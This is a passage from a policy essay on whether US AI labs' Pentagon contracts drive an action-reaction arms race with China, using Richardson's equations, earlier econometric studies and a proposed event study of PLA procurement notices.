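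The industry has also spent more on political influence. The Bulletin examined nine AI firms that had won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The five big defense contractors still spend far more. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, says leading AI companies have become influential by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

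Personal ties may matter more than these sums. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is a former executive at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in defense technology, sits on a board that advises the Pentagon. Neither man comes from a frontier lab. The administration's hostility to regulation also fits its wider politics, so it is hard to say how many of its decisions the companies changed.

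The firms want different policies. In its March 2025 proposals, Anthropic cited competition with China when it asked for tighter controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. Nvidia has used the same rivalry to argue against restrictions, saying that chip sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Their disagreement may still strengthen their shared belief that the United States is in a race it has to win.

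### Labs that ask for rules

Some of what the labs and their staff say fits the industry theory badly. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government for help with chips and power, but also asked it to test models for national security risks. The company opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed a California safety law. The head of Google DeepMind has called for a new agency to oversee frontier AI, and OpenAI employees are backing the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that wants stronger regulation. Amodei went further and called for a global slowdown, whereas a missile maker in 1958 had no comparable reason to ask for fewer missiles.

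Self-interest can explain only part of this. Rules burden a rich company less than a small competitor, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' position. But self-interest is a poor explanation for the employees, who could lose money if their company grew more slowly. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's penalties when it could have signed.

More plausibly, many people at the labs sincerely fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead, but sincerity does not make them good judges of the danger of a Chinese lead. Air Force analysts in the 1950s mostly believed their own estimates, and so did the CIA analysts who corrected them on bombers and then accepted the same assumptions about missiles.

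The two gaps ended when there was evidence that did not depend on the people who gained from them. In the bomber dispute, the Air Force supplied nearly all the data until CIA economists found a way to check it. The Arms Control Association describes a lasting form of the problem, in which the government hires firms to assess foreign threats that the same firms could win contracts to counter. The labs' 2025 awards partly fit this description, since they require the companies to forecast risks as well as supply models.

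Outsiders can check some of those forecasts more easily than anyone could check a missile count in 1958. If a lab exaggerated what China's open models can do, outsiders would probably find out within weeks. But if a lab tells an official that China is about to automate its command posts, the official has few independent ways to check the claim.

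## How to tell an action-reaction race from two separate build-ups

Rivals can arm at the same pace for separate reasons. American analysts in the 1950s were far from having a perfect count of both sides' weapons, but even that would not have shown whether the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States. Matching US and Chinese build-ups likewise can't settle the third step in the critics' argument, that Beijing does something it would not otherwise have done.

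Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, devised the standard model of action-reaction, the pattern in which one side's military step causes a step by the other. He began putting the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the model as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

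dy/dt = lx − by + h

- **x and y** are the two countries' levels of arms, here American and Chinese military AI.
- **dx/dt and dy/dt** are the speeds at which those levels change.
- **k and l** are the reaction coefficients. The first measures how strongly the United States responds to each unit of Chinese military AI, and the second how strongly China responds to each American unit.
- **a and b** are the cost coefficients. The more a country already has, the more it pays to keep it, and the less it adds. Richardson called this effect fatigue.
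- **g and h** are the two countries' ambitions, or what drives each to build even if the other has nothing. Richardson called them grievances.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He did not specify what x and y should measure. Smith considers this both a strength, because the model fits many rivalries, and a weakness, because the model is hard to prove wrong. For military AI, x could be spending, the number of models in use or the share of decisions that officers leave to machines. The two sides may also build different things, as in Smith's example of the old race between castle builders and makers of siege equipment. China could likewise respond to American planning software by hardening its networks, which a count of Chinese planning software would miss.

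### Two worlds with the same totals

The build-up stops when both speeds reach zero. If both cost coefficients are 1, the American reaction coefficient is 0.5 and American ambition is 10, the American level settles at 10 plus half the Chinese level. China behaves differently in each of two hypothetical worlds.

| | World A: China reacts | World B: China does not react |
|---|---|---|
| **China's reaction coefficient** | 0.5 | 0 |
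| **China's ambition** | 10 | 20 |
| **Final levels** | US 20, China 20 | US 20, China 20 |
| **Final levels if American ambition rises by 3** | US 24, China 22 | US 23, China 20 |

The first pair of totals is the same in both worlds, so it can't show that half of China's level in world A is a response to the United States, while none of it is in world B. The totals differ once American ambition rises from 10 to 13. In world A, the United States adds 3 units, China responds by adding 1.5, the United States responds with 0.75, and the responses keep shrinking until the totals settle at 24 for the United States and 22 for China. In world B, the United States adds 3 units and China adds none.

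The shape of the curves isn't a reliable way to tell the two worlds apart either. With these numbers, the two worlds approach 20 at different speeds. But if China's ambition in world B were 10, its cost coefficient were 0.5, and both countries started from a level of 10, the curves in the two worlds would match at every moment. China would still ignore any later American increase in world B, so world B would not be an arms race, because only the United States reacts.

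A shock can help distinguish a race from two separate build-ups only if it directly affects just one country. Suppose better commercial models raise American ambition in world B by 3 and Chinese ambition by 2. The levels settle at 24 and 22, the same as in world A after a purely American shock. An analyst who attributed the whole change to the Pentagon would wrongly conclude that China had reacted.

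If the two countries react strongly enough to each other, the build-up never stops. This happens when the product of the two reaction coefficients is greater than the product of the two cost coefficients, because each response is then larger than the increase that provoked it. In world A the products are 0.25 and 1, so the build-up stops. If both countries had a reaction coefficient of 1.2, the first product would be 1.44 and both levels would grow without limit. Richardson thought such growth could end in war.

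### What the statistical studies found

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support for it. Smith points out that spending can grow the same way when each country's own arms industry drives it, or when both countries are arming against a third.

Later researchers had better methods and mostly found less reaction than they had expected. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was independent. Where it seemed linked, Richardson's equations still fitted badly. Cusack and Ward (1981), in *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, found that an arms race model explained the three countries'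 budgets poorly from 1949 to 1978. They found much more support for the idea that American and Soviet leaders used military spending to manage politics and the economy at home.

India and Pakistan fit the model best. Their spending followed a fairly steady action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, note that even for the Cold War, the results are ambiguous and depend on how researchers set up the equations. In their own data, which cover more than a hundred countries from 1988 to 2003, rivals' spending had a small effect that could easily have been due to chance. Countries did spend more when others in their region spent more, but this may reflect imitation rather than fear.

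Countries may still react to their rivals, since the statistical studies could easily have missed such reactions. RAND's *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* concludes from history that foreign threats may be the most important reason great powers increase military spending.

One reason is secrecy. Cusack and Ward's results depended heavily on whose figures for Soviet spending they used. After the CIA revised its Soviet figures, Shishko returned to a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets in *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977). He tried two methods, but neither produced estimates useful for choosing an American strategy.

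Last year's budget is also usually a very good guide to this year's, whatever the rival does. China raised its defense budget by 7.2 percent in each of three years and then by 7 percent in 2026, to about $277 billion, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). Military AI is far too small a part of that total for the steady growth to show whether China is responding to the labs. The organizations that McFaul and colleagues studied in detail won AI contracts with a stated value of about $190 million a year in 2023 and 2024. If the PLA had doubled that amount in 2026, it would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the budget's growth.

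Common causes are harder to deal with than inertia. Gentilucci (2020), in *A causality analysis*, found a correlation of 1.00 between China's military spending and its economic output from 1989 to 2018, against 0.66 for the United States. Two series that both rise for thirty years will correlate closely whether or not one causes the other, so Gentilucci also ran a causality test and concluded that economic growth explains the Chinese increase. If China's military budget follows its economy, the total can respond little to US actions, but the PLA could still respond by changing what it buys.

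The common cause of the American and Chinese build-ups in military AI may be the technology itself. In *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, Shkurti Özdemir (2024) compared three explanations for the build-ups: reaction to the rival, domestic politics and industry, and the pull of new technology. Shkurti Özdemir concluded that all three played a part, but that technology was the main driver. The book came out a year before the Pentagon's large awards to the labs, so it can't show whether those awards had any effect.

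Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that reaction coefficients are unlikely to stay constant and that a model of only two countries leaves out too much. China's coefficient might have been low in 2023 and higher in 2026, and Beijing also has to consider India, Japan and Taiwan.

McCubbins (1983), in *Policy Components of Arms Competitions*, suggests the more promising approach of breaking a rivalry into many small contests between opposing weapons systems. Bombers and air defenses would be one such pair. For AI, a pair might be American models that find flaws in software and Chinese tools that repair them. A reaction should be easier to see in something so narrow than in a $277 billion budget.

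### Signs of a reaction

PLA purchasing can respond quickly to news about AI. DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, and by March a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that worked with DeepSeek, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Jamestown's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October that dozens of documents from the previous six months had called for tools based on the company's models, though Reuters could not verify all of these tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). But reacting to a free Chinese model is much easier than reacting to an American contract, so the lags in this table are only rough guesses.

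| Sign | Where to look | Likely lag | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PLA requests name American AI systems** | Published PLA requests | 2 to 6 months | The unit wants American chips, or a realistic enemy for training |
| **AI requests increase after an American announcement** | Published PLA requests | 3 to 12 months | Better or cheaper models, year-end spending, new bidding rules |
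| **Deadlines get shorter** | Published PLA requests | 3 to 12 months | Ready-made software takes less time to install |
| **More articles cite the labs' Pentagon work** | PLA newspapers and journals | 2 months for newspapers, 6 to 18 for journals | Authors want funding, or are curious about ChatGPT |
| **AI money appears outside the five-year plan** | Budget reports, suppliers' accounts | 1 to 2 years | Economic stimulus, or replacements for corrupt projects |
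| **Rules on human control become looser** | Regulations, training manuals, Chinese papers at the Geneva talks | 1 to 3 years | Better testing, lessons from other wars, distrust of officers |
| **The Pentagon does the same and cites China** | Memoranda, budget requests, contract notices, testimony | 1 to 12 months | Officials and suppliers cite China to win money |

American product names in Chinese procurement requests are the easiest sign to misread. In July 2025, the month of the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, a PLA unit asked for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run a simulation. A search for American product names would count this request as evidence of a reaction, although the unit wanted to use an American product rather than match one. A request for a Chinese equivalent of Maven would be much better evidence, especially if the buyer cited American progress as the reason for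 the deadline.

Timing can also be misleading. In August 2025, a month after the awards, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. DeepSeek's own success explains this at least as well as a reaction to the Pentagon would.

Probasco and colleagues found that deadlines in 2023 and 2024 were often only three to six months, so they may not get much shorter. The share of requests with deadlines under three months would be a better measure than the average deadline.

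Looser human control would be the most worrying sign and one of the hardest to see. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers talk as if a human must stay "in the loop", though this is not official US policy. Practice could therefore change in either country while the written rules stayed the same. In China, an early hint could come if PLA Daily stopped insisting on the commander's final say, but so far the newspaper has insisted on it more often each year.

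Signs that the United States is reacting to China matter just as much, because an action-reaction race requires both countries to react. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make faster but bad decisions. His question suggests that the United States reacts to its competitors to some degree, but it was hypothetical. If the Pentagon waived a testing rule and cited a particular Chinese system as the reason, that would be far stronger evidence than Hegseth's January memorandum, which names no country.

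People who look hard for warning signs tend to find them. Scharre described a 1980s Soviet computer system that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers got credit for sending in reports, so they sent in bogus ones. Smith similarly worries that arms race researchers have so many measures and time periods to choose from that they can keep searching until the results confirm what they already believed. They can guard against this by publishing their chosen signs, dates and thresholds before looking at the data.

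### Three dates and a comparison group

An event study compares what happened before and after a known date. For the labs' defense work, three dates stand out:

- **July 2025:** The Pentagon announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **March 2026:** Newspapers reported that American forces were using Claude to identify targets in Iran, shortly after OpenAI had agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified networks.
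- **May 2026:** The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies.

A researcher could count the PLA's AI requests in the six months before and after each date, and do the same for purchases unrelated to AI, such as fuel, uniforms and trucks. The second count shows how the AI requests would probably have changed anyway.

Suppose the PLA published 400 AI requests a month before July 2025 and 480 afterward, a 20 percent increase, while other requests rose 10 percent, from 2,000 to 2,200. (The real average for AI requests in 2023 and 2024 was about 375.) If AI requests had grown only as fast as the others, there would have been 440 a month, so the unexplained increase is 40 a month, or about 9 percent. By chance alone, a six-month total of 2,400 requests would typically vary by about 2 percent, so a 9 percent effect would be noticeable, but an effect of 3 or 4 percent would not.

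Purchases also fluctuate for reasons other than chance, so the researcher should repeat the calculation for months in which the Pentagon announced nothing. If six out of thirty such months show a jump of 9 percent or more, a jump that size in July 2025 is weak evidence of a reaction.

Comparing the PLA's AI purchases with its purchases of trucks and uniforms helps remove the effect of anything that affects all PLA purchases, such as a new accounting rule. It can't remove the effect of better AI models, which make AI purchases more attractive but not truck purchases. For that, the study needs a second comparison group, such as AI purchases by Chinese hospitals and city governments, which can buy the same models but have no reason to care about Pentagon contracts. If their AI purchases also outgrew their other purchases by 9 percent, better models would be enough to explain the faster growth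 in the PLA's AI purchases.

July 2025 is the least confounded of the three dates, though Washington also let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China that month. The PLA may also have reacted before then, because OpenAI had received its award in June and the Chinese business press had covered it. A side that expects a step can respond before it happens, and *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) discusses expectations as one of the main difficulties in estimating reactions.

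March 2026 is a much worse date for this test. The war with Iran had just begun, and the PLA would have studied it whether or not Claude was involved. Beijing announced its defense budget on March 5, in the first year of a new five-year plan. Investigators were also targeting the people who design and sell Chinese weapons. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #18* (2026) describes a widening campaign in which at least nine members of China's science and engineering academies had already lost their titles. If staff at weapons laboratories are afraid of being investigated, they may delay buying AI while the army keeps buying trucks. Comparing AI purchases with truck purchases would then make a real reaction look smaller. Stricter enforcement could distort the counts at all three dates. SecurityWeek reports that researchers connect recent penalties for military suppliers with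 closer oversight, including 2024 rules on competitive bidding.

May 2026 came less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trump met Xi in Beijing that month. May is also so close to March that either date could have prompted a response that took more than two months. For the slower signs in the table, March and May therefore have to count as one date.

The July test may already be possible, because McFaul and Bresnick's collection of PLA requests runs into 2026, although they have not published monthly totals. A fair test of May needs six months of later requests, so it has only just become possible.

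### What each position predicts

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **The labs' work feeds a race** | PLA requests for AI, above all for command and targeting, outgrow both comparison groups after the contracts | No difference within a year |
| **Holding back invites pressure** | Chinese flights near Taiwan and network intrusions decrease as American forces adopt AI | They increase, with no other likely cause |
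| **China follows its own course** | AI purchases stay on their earlier trend after all three dates | A clear break, and documents that give American adoption as the reason |
| **Chips and capability matter more** | Larger breaks after chip rules and the announcement of Mythos than after contracts | Larger breaks after contracts |

Testing the deterrence position requires different data from testing the others because it is about what China does with its forces, and purchasing records provide little evidence of that. China could buy more AI because of the labs' defense work and still become more cautious about Taiwan, in which case both the critics and the defenders of that work would be right.

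Finding no difference would also be weaker evidence than finding a clear break, because public requests don't show classified programs or reduced testing. If the July test found no difference, that would be strong evidence against a large response in ordinary purchasing but only slight evidence against a hidden one.

There is already some evidence that American chip policy affects what appears in PLA purchasing records. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for the data company WireScreen and found failed tenders and supplier shortages after American export controls, though banned Nvidia chips kept appearing in the notices. But a chip ban restricts what the PLA can buy, so its effects show up in purchasing records almost automatically. The effect of a Pentagon contract would be harder to find, even if it were just as large, because the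 contract can only change what the PLA wants.

### Notices that disappear

All of this depends on someone copying the notices while they are still online. The documents behind CSET's study of 2023 and 2024 are no longer accessible. NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* describes five notices about bidding misconduct that disappeared from a PLA website within days, including suspensions over projects to develop simulation and data analysis software. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* cites a study that found more than half of Chinese government websites were unreachable from abroad.

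The effect of missing notices depends on which ones disappear. Suppose again that AI requests rise from 400 to 480 a month and other requests from 2,000 to 2,200, but that a fifth of all the later notices vanish before anyone copies them. The researcher counts 384 and 1,760. Both totals seem to have fallen, but AI requests have still risen 9 percent relative to the rest, so using the comparison group corrects the error. If a fifth of only the later AI notices vanish, the researcher counts 384 and 2,200. AI requests then seem to have fallen 13 percent relative to the rest, and a real acceleration looks like a slowdown.

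Fewer requests for American products might also just mean that the PLA had become better at hiding them. WireScreen found that buyers adapted to export controls by using more shell companies and renting more computing power.

Researchers could deal with part of this by copying the notices every day, preferably from inside China, and recording when each one disappears. If AI notices began to disappear faster than others after a Pentagon announcement, that would suggest the subject had become more sensitive. It is too late to do this for the three dates in 2025 and 2026, so researchers have to rely on the copies that CSET, Jamestown and WireScreen made. These are hard to combine because CSET searched for AI in general, Jamestown for DeepSeek and WireScreen for Nvidia chips.
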